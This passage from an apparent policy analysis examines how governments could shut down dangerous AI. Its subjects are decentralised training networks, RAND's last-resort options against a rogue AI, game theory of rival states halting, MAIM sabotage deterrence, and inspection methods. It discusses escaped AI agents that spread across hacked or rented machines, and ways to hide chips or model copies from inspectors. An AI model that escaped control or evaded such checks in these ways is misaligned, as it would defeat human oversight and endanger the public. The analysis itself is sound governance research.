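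**Payments.** A government can ban exchanges from converting a network's currency into dollars. The closest precedent is Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of cryptocurrency payments. After the US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, companies cut it off and its use fell sharply, but the program kept running on the Ethereum blockchain because nobody could remove it. A federal appeals court later ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction software that nobody could own. An AI network is more exposed to this pressure because its participants have large electricity and hardware bills. But sanctions would take weeks to drive them away and would not affect volunteers.

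An internet provider can disconnect a customer once it has identified them. Identifying the customers taking part in training is harder, because low-communication training leaves long gaps between exchanges of data. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that participants could delay exchanges further to disguise the pattern. Lidin and colleagues counted participants using Bittensor's public ledger, but the ledger records account numbers, which can change hands, instead of names.

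**Chip supply.** Each Covenant participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. The participants were therefore mostly businesses or people renting from businesses, and cloud companies could identify many of them. But 20 participants with eight chips each would have only 160 in total. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so even if one customer had rented all 160, the total would have stayed well below the 750-chip limit in the new US rule on remote access. Gaming cards are even harder to control because shops have already sold millions.

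The "no off-switch" argument is therefore right about a kind of network that nobody has yet built on a large scale. Existing networks have several off-switches, but none is both fast and permanent. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how people can combine chips without reducing the number they need.

The law is less prepared than the technology for shutting down a network with no single operator. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, training Covenant-72B took about 130,000 chip-hours. That would cost a few million dollars at most, far below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. Cloudflare earns enough to meet the bill's revenue test, but from storage and network services, so the bill would probably not cover its part either. Congress could fix this by letting an emergency order apply to any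 company that provides an essential service to a dangerous system, even if the company did not build the system. This power would need narrow limits, because almost every internet business provides an essential service to somebody.

### When there is nobody to order

The machines in a network without a leader still have owners, and most owners would probably not want to take part in an attack on hospitals. An authority could publish evidence of the attack and ask them to switch off their machines. If three-quarters of the owners in the 125-machine example agreed, the model would almost certainly stop, at least until someone restored the missing parts. Developers could build in an alert that each owner may accept or ignore. They would also have to prevent forged alerts, or a competitor could use one to get owners to switch off.

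An appeal would work badly if an escaped agent had hacked the machines or was renting them under false names, because the real owners might not know their machines were being used. Security companies and cloud providers would have to find and clean the machines one by one while the agent looked for new ones.

A government could also cut its country's internet connections. Egypt's government did this for about five days in 2011, and the OECD put the direct cost at roughly $90 million. Such a cut would quickly stop a model split across the border, because the machines could no longer pass results to each other. Complete copies would keep running both inside and outside the country, though those inside could no longer reach foreign targets.

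### Last-resort measures

Nguyen is too optimistic in thinking that shutting down the whole internet, and nothing less, could guarantee a stop. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures for RAND. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened human well-being and the survival of the US government. He chose measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with global effect.

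| Measure | Would it work? | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Highly uncertain; buildings and built-in protection may shield the computers | Severe damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the global internet | Unlikely to be complete; might slow the AI's spread | Disruption of finance, public safety, industry and military operations |
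| Releasing specialised AI programs to remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power | Speculative | The new programs might themselves escape control |

Nuclear weapons would be a poor way to disable an AI's data centres. A global effect would probably take hundreds of detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. The data centres might also be better protected than homes and hospitals. Vermeer points out that the attack would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back. An AI with protected machines or back-ups might recover sooner than people would.

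An internet shutdown is less destructive but also hard to carry out. The internet has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that run its main connections are outside the United States. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect all the physical links quickly enough to be useful. Cutting the busiest ones would slow traffic, but it would still flow through the remaining links. Disrupting the services that direct traffic might work for a while, but they are designed mainly for human convenience and the AI might manage without them.

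Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the internet. The harm to the public would grow the longer the work took, so governments might have to restore connections before it was finished.

Specialised AI programs would do less damage if they worked, because they could target the rogue AI and leave other systems alone. But they would have to copy themselves across other people's computers, much as the rogue AI does. A program good enough to defeat a very capable AI would also be hard to test safely.

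Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together before a crisis. His study is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. He expects such measures to do less harm and carry less risk of retaliation where authorities can identify specific targets. They would be able to do so for most of today's networks, which use commercial storage accounts and rented servers.

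Authorities would first have to work out who or what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior US security officials advising the president, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. This is especially difficult when a network's owners are anonymous. Officials who could not tell whether a government, a criminal group or an escaped agent was paying for the machines would struggle to persuade another country to switch off its share of them.

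## Why rival states might keep their AI running

Suppose an AI agent attacks electricity companies in several countries, and at first nobody can tell whether it escaped from a laboratory or works for a government. The United States and China could both halt similar systems at home. Each may still leave its AI running, because stopping is expensive and the other may not stop. This can be a rational choice even for a government that would prefer everyone to stop.

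### A model of the choice

A simple model has two states that decide once, at the same moment, whether to stop their frontier AI or run on. It uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a catastrophe unless both states stop. If both stop, the chance is zero.
- *L* is what the catastrophe would cost each state.
- *c* is what a state loses by stopping, such as the work its AI would have done.
- *g* is what a state gains by running on while the other stops.
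- *r* is the extra loss from stopping alone, such as falling behind militarily.

If its rival runs on, a state expects to lose *pL* by running and *c* + *r* + *pL* by stopping. Running is better by *c* + *r*, however great the danger, because the model assumes that stopping alone prevents nothing. If its rival stops, the state loses *c* by stopping and expects to lose *pL* − *g* by running. Stopping is then better only if *pL* is greater than *c* + *g*. The outcome therefore depends on the size of *pL*:

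- Below *c*, neither state wants a joint stop, because it would cost more than the danger it removed.
- Between *c* and *c* + *g*, each state prefers a joint stop to both running on, but does better still by running on whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above *c* + *g*, each state stops if it is sure the other will. But "both run on" remains stable, since neither gains by stopping first. This is an assurance game.

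The table shows a state's expected gain or loss when *L* = 100, *c* = 2, *g* = 3 and *r* = 3. These values are invented and only illustrative.

| Chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Both run on | Run on while the other stops | Stop while the other runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −2 | −1 | +2 | −6 |
| 4% | −2 | −4 | −1 | −9 |
| 10% | −2 | −10 | −7 | −15 |

At 4%, both states would be better off stopping together, but each can improve its own result from −2 to −1 by cheating. Neither can therefore rely on the other's promise to stop unless somebody can enforce it. At 10%, neither state wants to cheat, but a state that stops alone gets −15, the worst result in the table.

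A state does better to stop if it thinks its rival will stop with a probability *q* greater than (*c* + *r*) / (*pL* + *r* − *g*). When *p* is 10%, this threshold is 5/10, so the state should stop if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. When *p* is 20%, the threshold is 25%. When *p* is below 5%, the state does better to keep its AI running even if it is certain that its rival will stop.

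In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a harder coordination problem than nuclear weapons. The argument depends partly on each country doing better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do. In the two-state model, this holds only while *pL* is below *c* + *g*, so a frightening enough incident would change the problem from preventing cheating to building confidence.

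### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

The two governments may disagree about the danger. If the United States puts *p* at 10% and China puts it at 4%, China will keep its AI running whatever happens. American officials who know this will keep theirs running too, so the less worried government's estimate determines what both do. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). The same incident might therefore alarm Washington more than Beijing.

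A joint stop is harder when more states are involved. Suppose five states must all stop, with the same losses and gains as before and *p* at 10%. Each must be at least 50% confident that *all four* others will stop. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 84% confident in each one, because 0.84⁴ is roughly 0.5.

States can have more reason to stop their AI if they expect to face the same decision again. With *p* at 4%, a state that keeps its AI running while the other stops gains 1 compared with a joint stop. If the other state then refuses to stop in any later incident, the first state loses 2 each time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile if, after each incident, there is at least a one-in-three chance of another. Dasdan objects that such results need patient players, a game with no known end and actions that everyone can see. Later game theory has relaxed the last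 condition, but a state still needs some reliable sign of whether its rival stopped. A catastrophe might also prevent a second round.

The most important assumption is that stopping alone achieves nothing. This is reasonable for an agent that has spread across both countries, but wrong for one that is still inside an American laboratory. If stopping a state's own systems removes a share *s* of the danger, stopping alone is worthwhile when *s* × *pL* is greater than *c* + *r*. At 10%, a state responsible for more than half of the danger would do better to stop its systems regardless of what its rival did. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had no reason to wait for a Chinese company before halting its own agents.

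The costs also depend on how long the stop lasts. If a stop of a few hours has a tenth of the costs and gains in the table, *c* + *g* falls from 5 to 0.5. Each state would then stop at a danger of just over 0.5% if it trusted the other. As with rival companies, a brief emergency stop is easier to agree on than a long one.

### Competition as a reason to refuse

American politicians often present AI as a contest with China. In September 2026 President Trump said that fears about AI and data centres were playing into China's hands and called them a "conspiracy", according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), an article on a conservative site that shares his view. In the model, that claim and his remark that whoever wins AI wins imply a low *p* and a high *g* and *r*, the combination least favourable to a joint stop. His government did, however, agree to AI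 talks with Beijing later that month. Britain's argument about models hosted abroad followed a similar logic to Trump's claims.

Not every refusal to regulate AI results from this rivalry. When Rand Paul blocked Senator Kennedy's kill-switch bill, he objected to regulating a whole industry in a day. RedState reports that Senate Republican leader John Thune saw no urgency and accused Democrats of blocking an older AI bill for political reasons. Kennedy said there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulation. None of the three, as quoted there, was refusing an offer from China to stop together.

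Estimates of *p* also differ widely within one party. According to A News, Kennedy warned that AI able to improve itself might, in the worst case, escape human control, while Thune saw no reason to hurry. A serious incident could quickly change the balance between such views, so politicians' earlier statements are a risky basis for predicting how Washington would behave in an emergency.

Chinese officials talk more readily about controls, but usually present them as a condition for progress. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car whose driver needs working brakes before accelerating. That April, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China needed systems for warning of AI risks and responding to emergencies. In the same speech, he called for greater technological self-reliance. China has long aimed to lead the world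 in AI by 2030. These statements suggest that Beijing wants to be able to stop its own AI, but neither man said in these speeches that China would stop at the same time as the United States.

Dasdan cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, since both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is good evidence about countries already at war but weaker evidence about two governments at peace that face the same accident, because Russia and Ukraine had no common danger that they could remove by giving up their drones.

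### The growing cost of switching off

As armed forces and businesses come to rely on AI, *c* rises. If it rose from 2 to 8 in the example, *c* + *g* would be 11, and even a 10% chance of catastrophe would leave the two states in a prisoner's dilemma. They would still prefer to stop together, but each would be tempted to cheat. Governments can lower *c* again by keeping back-up systems that work without frontier AI. These systems would make governments safer in an outage, but also more willing to cause one.

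Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly doubt in *Superintelligence Strategy* that countries would pause when a model showed a dangerous ability such as hacking, because armed forces want those abilities. A government might offer to stop its commercial AI but leave its military systems running. Its rival would have to accept this exception or demand to inspect military data centres, which few governments would allow.

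Reliance on AI also makes an incident politically harder to reverse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists dependence on AI among the developments that would be difficult to undo. It also warns that countries expecting restrictions might stockpile chips. Such a stockpile would raise *g*, because its owner could secretly keep its AI running after everyone else had stopped.

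### False alarms between rivals

An alarm may come from a rival that has reason to lie. Suppose China warns the United States about a dangerous agent and proposes that both countries stop their AI. American officials believe that *p* is 10% if the warning is genuine and zero if it is fake. If they think the chance that it is genuine is below 50%, their estimate of *p* falls below 5% and they do better to keep their AI running. If they think the chance is below 20%, their estimate falls below 2% and they no longer want even a joint stop.

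A country that fakes an alarm also loses *c* if it really stops its AI. It can still benefit if it secretly keeps its AI running and collects *g*, or if it is so far behind in AI that a joint stop hurts its rival much more. A leading country should therefore be most suspicious of a warning from a country that relies little on AI and will not let anyone check whether it has stopped. Technical evidence that the other side can test for itself, such as the attacker's software or stolen credentials, is more useful than a diplomatic assurance.

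This fear seems plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses the opposite deception, in which a country spreads disinformation to make its AI look less advanced and avoid provoking an attack. It also describes an honest mistake, in which American intelligence sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

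Nuclear history includes several false alarms. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning false. Retaliating could have killed millions of people. Shutting down AI for a few hours by mistake would do far less harm, although it could still hurt people in hospitals that relied on the systems. Governments can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence when the response is a brief halt, provided they keep essential services running.

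### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think threats could restrain rival states that don't trust each other. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country threatens to sabotage its rival's AI projects to deter it from trying to dominate the world through AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power will attack because both would be destroyed. But under MAIM a country acts before its rival has the weapon, rather than retaliating after an attack.

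A country that became alarmed would move up an escalation ladder:

1. It spies on the rival's project.
2. It sabotages the project covertly.
3. It launches open cyberattacks on the project's data centres.
4. It attacks the data centres or their power supply physically.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper presents MAIM both as a prediction of how great powers will behave and as an arrangement worth strengthening. It recommends clear escalation ladders, mutual inspection and data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It also mentions joint off-switches.

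In the two-state model, the threat of sabotage lowers *g*. If a state that runs on alone expects a 50% chance of sabotage that would wipe out its gain of 3 and cause a further loss of 1, its expected gain falls to 1. This lowers *c* + *g* from 5 to 3, so at a *p* of 4% each state would now stop if it were sure the other would. Stopping first would still be dangerous.

MAIM also assumes that sole control of superintelligence would let one country dominate the others. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that the United States or China could get far enough ahead, since their AI is probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a small lead could grow very fast once AI does AI research without human help, a process they call an intelligence recursion. It is still uncertain whether a lead would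 grow that fast, but countries might act on the fear that a rival's would, even if that fear proved wrong.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects works only if each country can see when the other has gone too far. AI Frontiers argues that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, can be misleading. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less hardware than rival models. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a country can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but needs a successful threat to get the inspections.

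Hendrycks and Khoja answer the demand for precise red lines by saying that a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough one, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They also point out that vague threats can work. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has brought down the US power grid. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't help a country see inside a rival's laboratory, and a country that sees too little may attack a harmless project.

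A threat of sabotage works only if the threatened country cannot protect its AI project. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay such a project. Developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, which slowed both countries without stopping either.

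Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's projects much easier to damage. Their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and an attack on the chip supply could set a country back by months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money away from the race. They argue more convincingly that attacks could delay a rival's AI than that attacks could prevent it, but a delay may be enough if the two countries use it to negotiate.

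A threat to destroy a country's AI programme works only if the country would rather back down. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or carries on and a rival destroys it, so it may decide to carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that carried on would also face rising costs and further escalation, and would reveal its hostile intentions. They add that even if threats didn't stop the country, they could steer it towards safer methods.

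This reply extends the threat from sabotage to wider punishment. MIRI expects that to be more dangerous, because attacks beyond the AI project could start a war. Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja see the country that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as defending itself. Each government could sincerely believe it is defending itself, which is a good reason to expect retaliation.

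Delaney later estimated the chances of MAIM working, taking China as the saboteur. He put the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%, the chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war at 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of success. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not.

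MAIM would also be a poor substitute for an emergency shutdown. It is meant to prevent a country from building a dominant AI, whereas an emergency may involve a model that is already running. A campaign of secret sabotage could make the emergency worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence works even if the attacker is not identified. But if an escaped agent damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might blame an American sabotage programme and retaliate just when it needed American help to find the agent.

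### What dispersed computing changes

A country can make its computing harder to monitor and sabotage by spreading it over many places. MIRI notes that if the hardware were of different types and run by different organisations, an attack would probably miss much of it, and that operators could switch machines off before the damage spread. If training ran across a dozen equal sites and sabotage closed four, the other eight could in principle continue at about two-thirds of the original speed. Delaney lists distributed training as a way for the United States to keep racing under attack, and recommends that those who prefer such a race to MAIM invest in it.

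A government that wanted to disperse its AI would do better to use its own chain of data centres than an open network of volunteers. Such networks still have far less computing power than frontier training uses, and a government would not want strangers handling its most valuable model. Its own sites would still need thousands of chips and large amounts of electricity, which satellites and spies could look for. Sabotage would take more resources and be less certain to work, but it would probably still be possible. It might also become more violent, since a country that could not stop a project by sabotaging one data centre might attack the power grid instead.

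A finished model is much easier to hide than a training run, because it can run on a few chips, whereas training may take 10,000 or 100,000, according to Barnett. After an ambiguous incident, a state could shut down its large data centres in front of inspectors and keep copies running elsewhere. A few copies would benefit it less than full operation would, so *g* might be small. But they might be enough for military planning or cyberattacks, and suspecting they existed would make each side less confident that the other had stopped.

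Computing spread over several countries creates a further difficulty. If China sabotaged part of an American network in Malaysia, it would be attacking a third country.

### When restraint is self-interested

Rival states may stop because they too fear losing control of AI. An AI that escaped everyone's control could harm the country that built it as badly as its enemies, so winning the race would be worth little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that fear of a rival's badly controlled AI could lead countries to threaten sabotage, and that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. Delaney adds that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own.

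This argument depends on how large and how widely shared the fear is. In the model, a *p* of 10% makes a joint stop attractive to both states, but each still needs to think that the other will probably stop. States that claim to fear losing control but privately estimate *p* at 2% or 3% will be tempted to cheat. Self-interest is a more reliable reason to stop when the danger comes mainly from a country's own systems. The Chinese Communist Party would have strong reasons to halt a Chinese model that was evading its censors and copying itself, whatever the Americans did.

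Countries may also overestimate what they would lose by stopping. In July 2026 RAND argued that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding and recovering from AI accidents. If *g* and *r* were each 1 instead of 3, the states in the example would be willing to stop at a *p* of 4%, provided each was at least 75% confident in the other. RAND expects resilience to matter most if AI incidents spread widely, which is also when governments would most need to stop.

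Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put more weight on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and would not try to slow AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons. A country that felt safe with its AI switched off would lose less by stopping first. But the same preparations might persuade that country that it could survive an accident without stopping its AI, and a rival might see its new defences as preparation for an attack.

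## Agreements to shut AI down together

Two governments might each be willing to stop their AI if they could trust the other to stop too. An agreement made in advance could help create that trust by settling who warns whom, what evidence is enough and how each side proves it has stopped. The United States and China had no such agreement in early December 2026, although they had begun to set up a channel for warnings.

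### The steps of a joint shutdown

In the earlier example of an agent of unknown origin attacking electricity companies, somebody has to notice the attack and find the machines behind it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by three researchers at MIRI, suggests tracing such an agent through its IP address. This could work quickly if the agent ran in a few data centres. If copies had spread to home computers, finding them all could be very difficult or effectively impossible. At the end of 2026, detection depends mainly on developers' own monitors and on victims such as Hugging Face, which noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did.

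The government that finds the agent then has to convince its rival with evidence that the rival's engineers can check. It might hesitate to share this evidence, because doing so can also reveal weaknesses in its own systems or how its intelligence agencies work. Companies would hold much of the evidence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London think tank Chatham House, points out that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. A channel between governments is therefore of little use unless at least one of them has heard from its own developers.

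Both sides also need to know what would justify a stop. They could base the trigger on the amount of computing used to train a model, a dangerous ability, or an event such as an attack. An amount of computing is easiest to define, but it doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. An ability, such as copying itself to new servers, is closer to the danger but harder to measure. An event is the clearest sign, but by then the harm has begun. The United States and China have not published any common trigger.

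The next step is for governments to order their own companies to stop, and it is the step they have come closest to testing. In June, Anthropic shut down two models worldwide within five hours of an American order. But that order relied on a disputed use of export law, and China has published no procedure for using its emergency powers to shut down AI.

There is almost no way to prove that shutdown orders worked. Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, and Nvidia's tracking software reports to Nvidia, not to a foreign government.

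The rules for restarting may decide whether anyone agrees to stop. If both governments must approve a restart, either can prolong the disruption to the other's economy. If each may restart alone, the first to do so gains an advantage and the other will probably follow. One compromise would be a shutdown that ends after 72 hours unless both sides renew it. Hospitals and power companies would get their AI back first, and the model behind the attack would stay off until engineers from both countries had examined the fault. The two countries have published no such rules. In June the US government let American organisations resume using Mythos before foreign ones, and a rival would want a written promise against similar favouritism.

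### Proposals for a joint halt

*Technical Requirements* compares five plans for halting dangerous AI. Its "Last-minute Wake-up" plan assumes that governments act only after AI has done serious harm. They would deal with the emergency, then put the world's AI chips under monitoring and either shut them off or allow only approved work. For the emergency, *Technical Requirements* suggests identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job sites, so that an AI agent could not easily rent servers or earn money. It also recommends circuit breakers to keep failures from spreading through stock markets, power grids or supply chains.

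Another of the plans, the Chip Production Moratorium, would stop factories from making new AI chips. The most advanced chips come from only a few dozen factories, which are large, expensive and fragile, so rival states could check that production had stopped without seeing what anyone was computing. A moratorium would not stop a model that was already running, but the researchers think it could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began soon enough.

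The paper also grades how ready each technical measure is. The researchers see no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting computing at the level of the whole site. They give their lowest grade, for measures that lacked even working prototypes, to tracking and controls built into chips. These preliminary grades date from July 2025. Nvidia's tracking software has appeared since then, but it depends on the owner's cooperation. So most of the ready measures require access to another country's buildings, and the obstacle to that is more political than technical.

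MIRI has also drafted an international agreement, which Barnett outlines. States would ban training above a set amount of computing and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit less effective, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous. The agreement would therefore mainly prevent dangerous models from being built, but its chip lists and inspectors would also be very useful in an emergency.

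The agreement would restrict research because the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Even at the slowest rate, a dangerous model would need only a 27th of today's computing after three years. A fixed limit on computing would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent, while a falling limit would require inspecting smaller and smaller clusters. To check compliance with the research restriction, governments might track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Many scientists would object, and some might move to a country that refused to take part.

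ControlAI proposes something closer to an emergency switch. If a world leader had evidence that a system trained with a certain amount of computing power was catastrophically dangerous, they would tell the other leaders. Each would then shut down every system trained with close to that amount. Every six months, all advanced AI services would close for five minutes as a drill, and those who refused would face penalties.

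The drills are the best part of this proposal. They would take ten minutes a year and show whether officials knew whom to call and whether hospitals' back-ups worked. They would be weak evidence that a country had shut down all its systems, since it could close its public services and leave a military cluster running. The trigger is also crude, because the amount of computing is a poor guide to danger and many harmless systems would stop along with the dangerous one.

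The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on what AI must never do. More than 300 scientists, policymakers and other experts have supported it, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. One of the red lines it suggests is the "termination principle", a ban on developing AI systems that people could not immediately shut down if they lost meaningful control over them. The principle covers how systems are designed but does not specify who would order a shutdown. Read strictly, it could also prohibit publishing the weights of any powerful model.

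The campaign wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Who would hold the switch

| Arrangement | What would start a shutdown | Who holds the switch |
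|---|---|---|
| An order like the American one of June 2026 | One government's decision | One state |
| Chip Production Moratorium | An agreement or, as a last resort, one state acting alone | Each state over its own factories |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above the limit | Each state, with rivals checking |
| ControlAI's international switch | A warning from any leader | Each state for itself |
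| Termination principle | Loss of human control | Unspecified |
| Chip licences that several states must sign | Enough states refusing to renew | Several keyholders |

A kill switch controlled by one state is the fastest to use, because nobody else has to agree. But it works only on the companies and machines that state can command, and other countries have good reason to move their AI out of its reach.

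If several governments held keys to a shared kill switch, a shutdown would not depend on each government's promise to stop its own machines. But every participating country would have to use chips that a foreign government could help to disable, which neither China nor the United States is likely to accept.

Governments are most likely to accept an arrangement in which each state stops its own AI, because it leaves their sovereignty intact. Its weakness is that each state must believe the others have stopped theirs.

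### What inspectors could prove

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the site uses 140 MW at full load. The country agrees to switch everything off but secretly removes 1,000 chips beforehand.

Inspectors can look for the missing chips by checking serial numbers at random. If a fraction *m* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* checks find none of them is about (1 − *m*)*ⁿ*. Here *m* is 1%, so 300 checks would give inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the country had removed only 100 chips, they would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

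A power meter works well if the whole site is supposed to be off. If lights, pumps and storage still used 2 MW, running the 1,000 chips would raise the reading to 3.4 MW, which would be hard to miss. But if the agreement let the site keep serving hospitals at half load, the same chips would add 1.4 MW to 70 MW, and ordinary changes in demand could hide them. A meter also doesn't show whether a chip is being used to read X-rays or plan an attack.

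A complete stop is easier to verify than a partial one, but it means giving up much more, because safe work stops too. Barnett describes a last resort for governments that don't trust the monitoring devices, in which they power down the chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. To let safe work continue, governments would need devices that can tell permitted from forbidden computing and withstand tampering by a state. So far, these are little more than prototypes and demonstrations.

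The checks become much weaker if the country spreads the 1,000 chips over 125 ordinary buildings, with one eight-chip server in each.

| Check | At the declared site | With the missing chips in 125 other buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Likely to find a gap | Shows that chips are missing, but not where they are |
| Inspecting the data centre | Shows whether the servers are off | Inspectors can visit only places they know about |
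| Watching power use | Shows a difference of 1.4 MW | Each server adds about 11 kW, roughly what a home car charger uses |

Each of those servers could run a copy of Mistral Large 4. At a tenth of Nvidia's advertised efficiency, the group could support about 17,500 agents. Training a new model on the same chips would take at least 100 times as long as on the full site. Verification can therefore give good assurance that a country has stopped training frontier models, but much weaker assurance that it has stopped using them.

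Counting works only for chips that somebody has recorded. In principle, governments could subtract the number of chips inspectors had seen from the number factories had made. Smuggled chips would still be missing from a country's own records, and the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 is larger than the number at the whole site in the example.

Barnett suggests that governments could make dispersed computing easier to find by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for the traffic of distributed training, or using their intelligence agencies. They could also require monitoring of smaller clusters, although inspectors would then have to enter many more businesses and universities. Watching internet traffic would reveal little about separate copies of a finished model.

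Military sites are a harder problem because even an honest government with nothing running there may refuse to let a rival look inside. Satellite pictures and records of electricity use and purchases could give some reassurance without a visit. They would be most useful for ruling out a very large hidden data centre.

Inspectors cannot confirm that every copy of a model has been deleted. Training leaves the weights on many chips and in many saved versions, and the developer could have made another copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. An agreement can establish that known machines are off, but the other side will have to assume that the model could be run again.

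### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

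The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said Beijing valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The difference may be mostly a courtesy to Trump, who prefers the new name, but a shutdown agreement would need shared definitions. If it covered incidents involving "super intelligence", a government could argue that an ordinary escaped agent was not intelligent enough to be covered.

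Economic officials have led much of this work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has often spoken for the American side. The link to trade may help the talks survive, because both countries want to keep their trade truce. But in an emergency, the people on the call would need to understand computer networks and have the power to stop a company.

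In November Bessent said the two governments were still establishing the channel, which would let either country promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

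Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a general remark by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

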